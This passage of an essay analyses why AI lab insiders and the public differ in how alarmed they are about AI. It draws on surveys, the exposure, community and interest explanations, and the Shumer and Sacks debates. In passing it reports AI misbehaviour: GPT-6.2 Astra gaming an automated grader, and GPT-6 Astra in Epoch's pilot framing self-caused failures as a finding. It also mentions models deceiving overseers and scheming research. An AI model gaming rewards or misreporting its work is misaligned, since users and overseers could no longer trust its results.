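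Field suggests that many skeptics may simply not know the arguments, but the survey supports this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers, who are both worried and familiar with the terms, may account for much of the pattern. All nine average ratings that Field reports for them are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered those questions.

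Within the survey, Field randomly gave each person one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that avoided the subject of extinction. Concern rose slightly after people read them, but not by enough to rule out chance. This does not refute Field's explanation, because reading one text for a few minutes is very different from knowing a subject. But it does suggest that experts unfamiliar with the arguments will not change their minds as soon as they encounter them.

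The worried experts also had a gap in their knowledge, as they were slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine learning concepts. Neither group, then, knew more about every part of AI.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

These surveys don't show what the staff of a frontier lab think. The closest evidence comes from *The AI expectations gap*, by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026). Their employer, Anthropic, polled 1,334 of its staff in August 2026, and the polling firm Morning Consult put most of the same questions to 10,980 US adults. Ninety-one percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public.

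They disagreed much less about what AI can do now than about what it will be able to do in the future. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already plan, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional.

| Expectation | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already carry out a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
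| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 (workers only) | 28% | 75% |

Depending on the task, between 19 and 40 percent of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2 percent of Anthropic's staff. Americans who regularly used AI at work expected more of it than those who had never tried AI tools, but still far less than the staff did. Fifty-six percent of these regular users expected AI to handle at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28 percent of those who had never tried the tools and 96 percent of the staff.

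The gap on the Nobel question may be wider than reported. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the analysis left out members of the public who answered "don't know", who made up 12 to 21 percent depending on the question. Counting them would lower the public's 39 percent to between 31 and 34 percent. Staff had no "don't know" option, although they could skip a question. The summary also notes that the public sample came from an opt-in panel and that Anthropic did not weight its staff's answers.

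Public expectations may be changing. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that when Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, the 39 percent had risen to 44 percent. The rise is probably too large to be due to chance. Morning Consult collected the new answers between 17 and 24 September, after Coxon's resignation, but the survey cannot show whether the news about him, the progress of AI or something else caused the rise.

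People can expect AI to become very capable without expecting it to kill people. Sacher and colleagues asked about AI's abilities, how widely people would adopt it, how independently it would work, how much time it would save and whether displaced workers would find new jobs, but not about catastrophe. There is very little representative data on the p(doom) of staff at Anthropic or any other lab. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people building AI worry it could severely damage or destroy humanity, but "many" is a journalist's impression, not a count. Some lab researchers have stated their odds publicly, and AI company employees signed an open letter in July 2026, but people who speak out may be more worried than colleagues who stay quiet. Others may stay quiet because they fear for their jobs. The surveys described here are consistent with either a small minority or a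 clear majority of lab staff having a p(doom) above 10 percent.

### Hope and alarm in the same people

Many people hold some version of both the optimism of experts and the alarm of some insiders. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a study by Luye Bao and colleagues that sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. Another 21 percent of the scientists were simply positive about AI, compared with 4 percent of the public. The risks in the study were social ones, so it does not show that 41 percent of AI scientists fear extinction. Its results still mean that a question that makes people choose between "excited" and "concerned" will misdescribe a large part of the profession.

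Anthropic's staff gave similarly mixed answers about the economy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the survey, most expected US unemployment to exceed 12 percent in 2030, about three times the current 4.2 percent. When Anthropic's economists fed each person's answers into a model of the economy, the median result for growth in 2030 was 17.1 percent for staff and 5.4 percent for the public, compared with actual US growth of 2.2 percent in 2025. The predictions of a boom and of mass unemployment both follow from the belief that AI will soon be able to do most of the work people now do. That belief also underlies many insiders' fear of losing control of AI, which is why someone can join a frontier lab hoping to cure diseases and still think the work might end in catastrophe.

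## The view that insiders see what is coming first

Many people in the AI industry think others don't share their outlook because they haven't yet seen what insiders have seen. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026*, describes a familiar complaint that outsiders fail to appreciate how fast AI is advancing and think that progress has stalled or that the technology only produces "slop". Goldman was writing about optimists, but alarmed insiders make the same complaint. According to the exposure explanation, lab staff change their minds about AI earlier than everyone else because they use models before the public does, give them long and difficult work, and watch one model replace another.

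### Early access, long tasks and the trend

Insiders do have a head start. VandeHei and Allen report that the big labs have early training data on future models months in advance. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser. *AI #163*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter on AI, reports that Anthropic gave the model to cybersecurity companies so that they could fix the flaws, but kept it from the public. Ordinary customers had to wait until June for a version with added safeguards.

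Some of what insiders see never reaches the public. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in *Import AI 443* (2026) that the labs were using AI to speed up AI research, and that governments might have to force companies to disclose more about it. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and judged that AI assistance probably accounted for most of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. He also cites two economists who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, but outsiders cannot settle what caused it without the internal data.

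Insiders also use AI differently. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that the June model had become a partner in designing a product, while earlier models had only written the code. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes him saying that it took measurements and checked that a bug was gone before reporting it fixed. Cherny was promoting his employer's product, but people with nothing to sell have had similar experiences. In Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, a programmer who had stopped coding in early 2023 describes connecting most of a dozen or so email, messaging and calendar services to a personal tool in one weekend, without needing to look at the code.

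Few workers had experiences like these at the start of 2026. The Indian Express article *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reports that 38 percent of employees told Gallup in late 2025 that their workplace had integrated AI, a share that had stopped growing. In a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 80 percent of firms said AI had made no difference to their productivity or employment.

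The trend is hard to see from ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi thinks for "a thousand household uses" Anthropic's most powerful public model is not noticeably better than the cheaper one below it. If an older model already writes a good birthday message, a newer one has no room to improve. People notice the improvement only when they give the newer model work the older one could not do.

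### The manager and the data scientist

VandeHei and Allen illustrate the argument by contrasting a mid-career manager with an Anthropic data scientist. The manager has little time to experiment and finds AI sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive. The data scientist watches models exceed the most optimistic expectations and is sometimes spooked by what they do.

Suppose both of them try a new model on the same morning. The manager asks it to shorten an email, which the previous model already did well last spring, and concludes that little has changed. The data scientist gives it a week's worth of analysis that the previous model botched, and it succeeds. Both have judged their own evidence sensibly, but the data scientist has further evidence that models are improving, while the manager has learned almost nothing about what to expect from the next one.

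VandeHei and Allen drew these characters as types. Their data scientist sees the models but also spends nights and weekends with other AI obsessives, so the same person could serve as an example for the community explanation. Separating the two explanations would require a data scientist who sees the models but doesn't socialize with AI obsessives, or someone who socializes with them but never sees the models.

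In Anthropic's own survey, its staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, but not about what it would soon be able to do. This suggests that the gap comes more from staff extrapolating from a trend than from their private access to better models, which should have made the two groups disagree more about the present. Outsiders could in principle extrapolate from the trend too.

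### Two statements from early 2026

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, wrote on 25 January 2026 that he had never seen "such a yawning inside/outside gap". He said people in San Francisco were putting teams of AI agents in charge of their lives and consulting chatbots before every decision. He also said that restrictive company IT policies might have created a generation of office workers who would never fully catch up. *Thanks But No Thanks on the Claudeswarms, Kevin Roose* acknowledges that he was partly joking, but offers the less flattering theory that San Franciscans think AI is becoming a god because it is becoming a software engineer, which many of them already worship.

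Matt Shumer's essay *Something Big Is Happening* (2026) appeared on X about two weeks later and reportedly drew more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's article on it. Shumer called the gap between public perception and reality "enormous and dangerous". He said most people were judging AI by tools from 2023 and 2024, while he could describe a piece of software in plain English, leave for hours and come back to find it finished. He also cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every four to seven months.

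Neither statement is good evidence about fear of extinction. Roose was writing about how people use AI, and Shumer told CNBC that his core message was for workers to start experimenting with it. Shumer also had a business interest in the subject because he ran an AI startup, and he did not work at a frontier lab. He seems to have changed his mind through heavy use of commercially available tools, which supports the exposure explanation's claim about daily work more than its claim about secret models.

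### How far the pandemic comparison holds

Shumer's essay opens by asking readers to remember February 2020. In the passage, which the blog ma.tt (2026) reprints, a few people are talking about a virus overseas, and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seems to have spent too long on strange websites. About three weeks later, offices close and children are sent home. The comparison appeals to people in technology partly because many of them remember noticing the threat of Covid early. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, recalls that everyone in tech understood how quickly a virus could spread, though he rejects the comparison with AI.

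People who notice exponential growth early can know something others miss. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, about 100,000 will be infected a month later. Someone who does this calculation in the first week has a basis for the forecast but may still look foolish to neighbors who have never met an infected person.

Early data are a much weaker guide to where growth will stop. In the logistic curve, the simplest model of growth with a limit, the growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where r is the rate at the start, N is the number of cases so far and K is the limit. At 100 cases, an outbreak that will end at 10,000 is growing 1 percent more slowly than it would with no limit, and one that will end at 10 million is growing 0.001 percent more slowly. No real count of cases is accurate enough to tell the two apart, even though one will end up a thousand times larger than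 the other.

Epidemiologists in February 2020 knew more than how fast cases were doubling. They knew that almost nobody was immune to the new virus, so infections could reach the billions, and hospitals were already recording deaths. People watching AI have a doubling time, but no comparable knowledge of where the growth will level off or at what point, if any, AI would escape human control. They can reasonably expect a few more doublings, but predicting catastrophe requires a separate argument about what very capable AI would do.

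The comparison also relies on an alarm that everyone remembers because it came true. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never became an epidemic. SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003 and then stopped after about 8,000 cases, largely because health authorities isolated the sick. Calling SARS a false alarm would be unfair, since the alarm helped to stop it. To measure fairly how often early warnings are right, researchers would need a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, and a way to classify the disasters that people prevented. Without that, February 2020 shows that a small group can be right while most people are unconcerned, but not how often that happens.

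Pavón objects in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that a virus spreads regardless of human institutions, whereas the adoption of AI depends on markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules. This is a good reason to expect offices to change more slowly than Shumer suggests. It is less reassuring about an AI catastrophe, because a lab can use a new model for its own research without waiting for customers to buy it.

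### Seeing ability and seeing danger

Many people accept that AI is improving quickly and remain calm. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agree with Shumer that AI can do long, complex tasks at record speed, but call his tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, gave it an undocumented miniature keyboard, which it turned into a game console with six games on the first try. He sounds delighted in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, where he calls the model "almost" AGI.

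People inside the labs also disagree about AI risk. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarizes an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen interviews. Some researchers believed people would always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it became, while others thought AI had crossed a critical threshold and all training of new models should stop. Anonymous interviews cannot show how many researchers hold each view. But if colleagues at the same companies can reach opposite conclusions, inside access alone is not enough to make someone alarmed.

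Defenders of the exposure explanation can reply that insiders see how models behave as well as what they can do. A researcher who watches a model deceive its overseers has evidence of danger, and staff who test different things may reasonably disagree about it. But some of this evidence is public. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* warns users that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra may pursue what an automated grader rewards instead of what they asked for. A more modest version of the explanation is therefore better: exposure makes people expect very powerful AI soon, which makes the question of control urgent, but their answer to that question depends on something else.

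### Whether daily use misleads

Software engineers may also be watching AI do what it does best. Code is relatively easy to check, and AI developers have concentrated on it. If insiders assume that progress in programming extends to all other work, their closeness to the technology could make their judgment worse.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this on its own work. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to hand over three of his tasks to AI agents, which failed all three. In October the group gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that meeting 65 percent of the requirements still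 means failing the task, since a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models were generally better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard in November either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, but the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so someone who knew only the benchmarks would have missed most of the difference.

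Even at the labs, much of the work is harder for AI than benchmark trends suggest. Naam uses internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a length 33 times OpenAI's figure. If AI's performance on real work followed METR's trend, that gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 20 to 35 months. Naam argues that performance on real work is improving more slowly than that, so the gap is growing.

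The best reply comes from work outside software. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as audio editing, product images and architectural drawings, at least as well as a paid professional. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 41.3 percent in November 2026, and that programming projects were among those that still often went wrong. The index leaves out client conversations and projects that last for months, and the Center for AI Safety, which warns about AI risk, helped create it. Even so, the sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to dismiss as an illusion shared only by programmers.

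Epoch's results also matter less for some dangers than for others. An AI that draws cluttered charts could still break into computers or copy itself to a new server, which are software tasks. Poor research judgment is more reassuring, because the fear that AI will rapidly improve itself depends on it being able to run good experiments.

### What should happen if exposure explains the gap

If exposure is the main cause of alarm, people with more access should be more alarmed. Lab staff who test unreleased models should worry more than colleagues who handle office leases, and surveys should find more worry among people closer to the industry. Outsiders should also become as worried as insiders once they get the same tools.

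By late 2026 many people outside the industry could use advanced models. In September OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to subscribers paying $20 a month, while Anthropic's rival model required a plan costing at least $100, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. But a manager who subscribes may go on using the model for emails rather than for the work a data scientist would give it. And people who do hand their errands to agents will often see them fail. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes a test in which agents overlooked having to collect a child from school 79.5 percent of the time. Wider use could therefore make some people more skeptical. Americans were about as concerned about extinction in April 2026 as in April 2023, even though AI had become better and more widely available, but few of them had used it as lab staff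 do.

The timing is a bigger problem for the explanation. Seeing models weeks or months before the public could explain a disagreement that lasts about that long, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about superintelligence long before any capable model existed. Early access therefore cannot have caused their alarm, though it could explain why people who later joined the labs came to believe them, and why many now think the danger is close. Comparing the accuracy of insiders' and outsiders' forecasts is a separate test of how well insiders see what is coming.

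## The view that the alarm comes from the community and its interests

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom reached their conclusions by argument, and people who found the arguments convincing built institutions around those ideas. The community explanation starts from this history and traces the alarm to who joins the insiders' circle and how they influence one another. The interest explanation is about what happened once large companies were selling AI and could benefit from talk of catastrophe. Critics often give both explanations at once, although only the first assumes that insiders mean what they say.

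### Who joins

Suppose that 5 percent of computer science graduates have a high p(doom), and that they are ten times as likely as the others to go into AI safety. Out of 10,000 graduates, 500 are alarmed and 9,500 are not. If 10 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second enter the field, it gains 50 alarmed people and 95 others, so about 34 percent of its members had a high p(doom) on arrival. That is about seven times the rate among all graduates, and an observer could mistake the difference for an effect of studying AI safety.

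Selection can happen more than once. If the 50 are three times as likely as the 95 to move on to a group that works specifically on extinction, they will make up 61 percent of that group. Selection can also reduce the share of alarmed people, because some people with a high p(doom) refuse to work for a company they think is endangering everyone. If people with a high p(doom) are half as likely as other graduates to take a job at a frontier lab, they will make up less than 3 percent of its staff. Selection therefore explains alarm at safety nonprofits more easily than alarm among lab engineers, many of whom may have come for the pay or the technical work.

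The tenfold figure is invented, and the real one is unknown. But people with little fear of AI have less reason to use some of the field's entry points. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours lists jobs that it thinks could reduce extinction risk, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. That growth could weaken the selection, because a fashionable and well-paid field attracts people who mostly want a good job.

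Selection and learning can produce the same survey results, so either could explain why the safety researchers in Field's survey were so worried. Telling them apart would require knowing what people believed before they entered AI safety, and what people who considered entering but decided against it believe now.

### Friends, funders and a common language

People who join share much more than an employer. Transformer describes some researchers who live with, date and socialize online with only one another. Funders and the people they fund often work in the same few buildings in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. Researchers who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, must earn the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment for a living. When David Krueger, the Montreal professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided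 academic journals and conferences, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

Funding can shape a field without changing anyone's mind. If most grants go to people who take the risk of extinction seriously, a skeptic may find a job elsewhere. Vocabulary can have a similar effect. A newcomer asked for their "timeline" may say 2030 or 2060, but the question presupposes that human-level AI will arrive.

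Discussion may then push the group further in the direction it already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarization. For example, *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) says that people who oppose the minimum wage are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives an example in which people rate how likely a product is to reach a sales target, on a scale from zero to eight. A group whose median answer is six before discussion will usually settle on seven, and one that starts at three will usually settle on two.

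This could happen in two ways. Members of a worried group mostly hear new reasons to worry, because those are the reasons their colleagues have thought of. They may also want to take the danger at least as seriously as the people they admire do. People could add to the effect by copying earlier choices (an information cascade) or hiding private doubts (preference falsification). The same processes should make a university department that finds talk of extinction silly even more dismissive of it, so polarization could widen the gap from both sides.

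*Deliberative Distortions?*, a study of discussion groups, distinguishes polarization, in which members adopt more extreme views, from convergence, in which they come to share the same view. Insiders have not converged on a number, since their public estimates of p(doom) range from around 10 percent to 99.99 percent. Discussion could still have raised their average estimate, but showing that would require estimates from the same people before and after they joined.

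### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

The best-known academic account of this community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. Ahmed, who studies technology and society, told the philosophy podcast *Overthink* (Episode 101) that she and four colleagues at Princeton began by looking at what Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was paying for. They wanted to know how a sudden inflow of money would affect a group that was already close-knit and well placed to have influence.

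The study treats AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and examines how its forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions work. Its central claim is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. It opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, then spends evenings reading forum posts about making those models safer. The student eventually realizes that the community behind these choices is also shaping how journalists and policymakers think about AI.

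Ahmed has since put the argument more sharply. According to the podcast page for *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she sees the AI safety community as propped up by a sense of urgency that it keeps reproducing. On Overthink, she said that because members think time is short, they post research on forums without peer review, others quickly build on it, and the new work adds to the urgency.

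This mechanism is plausible, but the study describes practices and does not measure beliefs, so it does not show how much lower p(doom) would be without the forums and fellowships. It also largely leaves out parallel communities, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than, for example, the field of AI ethics, whose researchers often criticize AI safety and have their own conferences, funders and favorite books. Ahmed is a critic as well as an observer. In a conversation published as Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she warned policymakers against the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety. But she said on Overthink that most of the alignment workers she had interviewed for a separate study were "very earnest", and that she did not want to discard everything the community was working on.

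*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) partly supports her colleagues' concern about how the field checks its knowledge. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central result. Nine discussed their own limitations in some substance. Navaie coded this small pilot alone, and its margin of error allows for outside checks in up to 28 percent of such papers. Still, the researchers seem to be candid about their doubts but rarely have outsiders test their results.

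Transformer describes a more specific worry, from researchers who reviewed studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They compared these studies to research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped that chimpanzees could talk read too much into the animals' gestures. People who already expect AI to go rogue could make the same mistake with a model's odd behavior. The reviewers wanted stricter experiments because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

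### How the community answers

Members reply that they argue with each other constantly. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own view of the world rather than defer to other people's opinions. Their answers differed more than an outsider might expect, and some named a lack of independent thinking as one of the community's mistakes. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, raises the concern that some newcomers are confused by the arguments but come to believe the conclusions anyway.

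A community that publishes complaints like these is not a cult, but its members can still disagree fiercely within a narrow range. Two safety researchers who put p(doom) at 20 and 80 percent disagree widely, yet both estimates are far above the median of 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. Views in the wider industry are more varied. Qureshi summarizes an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has found people in San Francisco who are sincerely optimistic, people who think the technology cannot be stopped, people who fear joining a permanent underclass and people who hope to build a worthy successor to humanity.

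Another reply is that members make public, dated forecasts, which few social movements do. Ahmed told Overthink that she was curious what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would be saying when the time was up. Dated forecasts make it possible to ask, but they test beliefs about AI's progress better than beliefs about catastrophe, because a forecaster can be right about every new ability and wrong about where it leads. Precise numbers can also make a guess seem better founded than it is.

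The most general reply is that every expert field selects its members and becomes somewhat closed. Transformer concedes this, and notes that academics marry each other so often that the trouble couples have finding jobs at the same institution has a name, the "two-body problem". People who are fascinated by earthquakes become seismologists, and nobody thinks less of seismology for it. But earthquakes keep happening, so a seismologist with a bad theory will eventually be proved wrong. Philosophers of religion are a less comfortable comparison. They are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, probably in large part because believers choose the subject, and no event is likely to settle whether God exists.

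AI safety falls somewhere between the two. Researchers can test whether today's models deceive people or resist correction, but they have no series of AI catastrophes against which to check the warnings. Navaie points out that the field has to rely on sparse, indirect evidence because testing to the point of failure could be disastrous. The effects of selection may therefore last longer than in a field where people regularly find out when they are wrong.

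### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

Lee Vinsel, a professor at Virginia Tech who studies technology and society, coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He meant criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about how powerful a technology is but turns the promises into threats. His main target was critics, who can do this without any company asking them to. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to the companies themselves. It described claims that a technology could ruin us all as "what people tell you when they’re selling something".

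In this sales pitch, an executive would warn that AI may soon be powerful enough to end civilization, and a customer or investor who half believes it would conclude that the same AI must be able to run a call center. Transformer describes a related tactic, "safety-washing", in which a company says that the technology is dangerous, that worse people will build it first unless the company hurries, and that its own version will be safe. According to Ahmed, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru says that activists who want to halt AI also exaggerate what the systems can do when they call them too powerful to keep developing.

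A second way to gain is regulatory capture, in which an industry takes control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of US airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major ("trunk") airline. The conservative outlet published it after Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices, with METR as a model. Sam Altman accepted the proposal for OpenAI within a day.

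David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was previously his AI czar, replied on 13 September that if the two companies' unreleased models were frightening, they should slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post, which says that if they did not, "we’ll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He also told them to stop pretending that METR was independent, given its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The next day, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quoted him as saying of the public mood, "I think this is becoming a panic."

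The economic argument is sound but limited. Suppose an audit costs $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05 percent of it on the audit, while a startup with revenue of $20 million spends half of its revenue. Townhall contrasts this fixed cost with legal liability for harm, which grows with what a product does and would cost the big companies more. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI and that strict European product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026.

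But a law that covered only the largest models would spare most startups. Townhall names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, but also reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year, so it could easily afford an audit. Rules would threaten Meta only if they made it harder to release models for anyone to download. Sacks's test also has a weakness, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival, and an agreement between rivals to slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei wanted the government to mediate for this reason. Sacks dismissed that concern, then advised the two companies "to agree not to build" superintelligence.

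Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two early investors in Anthropic, also fund groups that campaign for AI safety. Townhall infers that Anthropic's owners are funding the calls to regulate it. The community explanation fits the same facts at least as well, since both men may have backed the company and the campaigners because they feared AI. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and is now one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix that profit was at most half of the motivation at AI companies. Torres thinks Google and Microsoft invested to make money, but the founders of the leading labs were pursuing ideas about superintelligence that they had absorbed from the movement.

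### What the alarm costs the companies

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has supplied arguments both for and against the view that alarm serves the AI industry's interests. In January 2026 he complained that "90% of the messaging" was about pessimism and the end of the world. According to TechSpot, he feared this was "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful. If he is right, alarm is a poor way to promote AI. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) reports that in the same interview he also said chief executives were "obviously" advocating for themselves.

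Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Huang asked a Goldman Sachs conference, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Townhall's *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'* (2026) presents this as a comment on AI companies, but Axios's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026) describes it as a comment on cybersecurity firms, so the remark is weak evidence about the labs. Later that month Huang did accuse AI leaders directly. A *Fortune* headline quotes him as saying of them, "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). Financial Express' *'Scaring people is unnecessary'* reports that he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero and said companies calling for a slowdown were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have".

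Huang's complaints are compatible if fear hurts the industry as a whole but helps a few firms. He clearly has an interest of his own too, because Nvidia sells chips to almost every lab and would lose from a general slowdown even if Anthropic and OpenAI gained on their rivals.

The public's reaction also hurts AI companies. Qureshi summarizes Sun as describing a growing backlash that ranges from political organizing to violence and comes more from distrust of corporate power than from technical fears. In September 2026, when Anthropic was aiming to go public in October, Townhall cited a CNBC report that the company's filing would list backlash against AI as a business risk. Warnings of extinction did not create all of this hostility, and fears about jobs probably matter more. But a company that wanted to be popular would be unlikely to tell people that its product might kill them.

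Staff who hold share options have a financial reason to stay calm. A share option is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. Suppose an engineer has the right to buy shares at $40 and they now trade at $80, a gain of $40 on each. If a government-ordered pause cut the share price by a quarter, to $60, the gain would fall by half. An engineer who wants to protect that money has a reason to avoid saying anything that makes a pause more likely. Some people have acted against this incentive at their own expense, as Coxon did by giving up his equity. But the incentive would reverse if warnings impressed investors and never led to binding limits.

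This suggests a way to tell self-interested alarm from other kinds. A company that profits from fear would stress how powerful AI will soon be, present itself as the responsible developer and favor rules it can easily meet. It would be much less keen to publicize faults in its current products or to stop development. Some evidence matches this pattern. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff faced a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides, and another former employee described lawyers and communications staff searching research for anything unflattering.

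The interest explanation best fits the public statements of executives. It poorly explains the warnings of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who had no AI product to sell, and of the campaigners who want AI development to stop altogether. Ahmed told Overthink that those campaigners were not particularly well funded. Even an executive's warning can be both sincere and useful to the company. Companies may employ people with many different opinions and choose those whose beliefs suit the business to speak publicly.

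### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if insiders were alarmed only because of their friends and employers, it would not follow that AI is safe. Rejecting a belief because of how someone came to hold it is called the genetic fallacy. For example, a man may think his house has a gas leak because his anxious mother taught him to expect one, but there may still be a leak.

How people came to share a belief affects how much others should learn from their agreement. Suppose ten experts all call AI dangerous, and each is twice as likely to say so if it is dangerous as if it is not. A listener starts out thinking the chance of danger is 1 percent. If each expert judged the question independently, the listener should double the odds ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024 and raises the probability to about 91 percent. If nine of them adopted the view of the tenth, the listener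 has heard one judgment and should go up to only about 2 percent. If the organizers of an event invited only experts who already thought AI dangerous, the listener should stay at 1 percent, because the ten would have agreed whether or not AI was dangerous.

Insiders' views on AI risk are only partly independent of one another. Many insiders read the arguments before they joined the field and judged them convincing. But most people who read the same arguments and were unconvinced went into other work, and few surveys look for them. Polling them would be more informative than counting how many people in the field agree.

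The same reasons for doubt apply to skeptics. Huang, whose estimate is zero, sells the chips, and academics in a department where everyone dismisses the subject may have picked up that attitude from each other. Sacks admitted in his post that he did not see what the companies saw in their labs.

Agreement is also not the only kind of evidence. If a model hides its actions from its overseers in an experiment that anyone can repeat, it does not matter who ran the experiment or whom they live with. The lack of replications in Navaie's sample is therefore a bigger problem for the field than its members sharing houses.

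## The view that the public has good reasons of its own

The fourth explanation is about the wider public, unlike the exposure, community and interest explanations, which are about insiders. People may believe that an AI catastrophe is possible and still care more about jobs, schools, electricity bills and the conduct of AI companies, because those problems are closer and easier for them to influence.

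### The reasons people give

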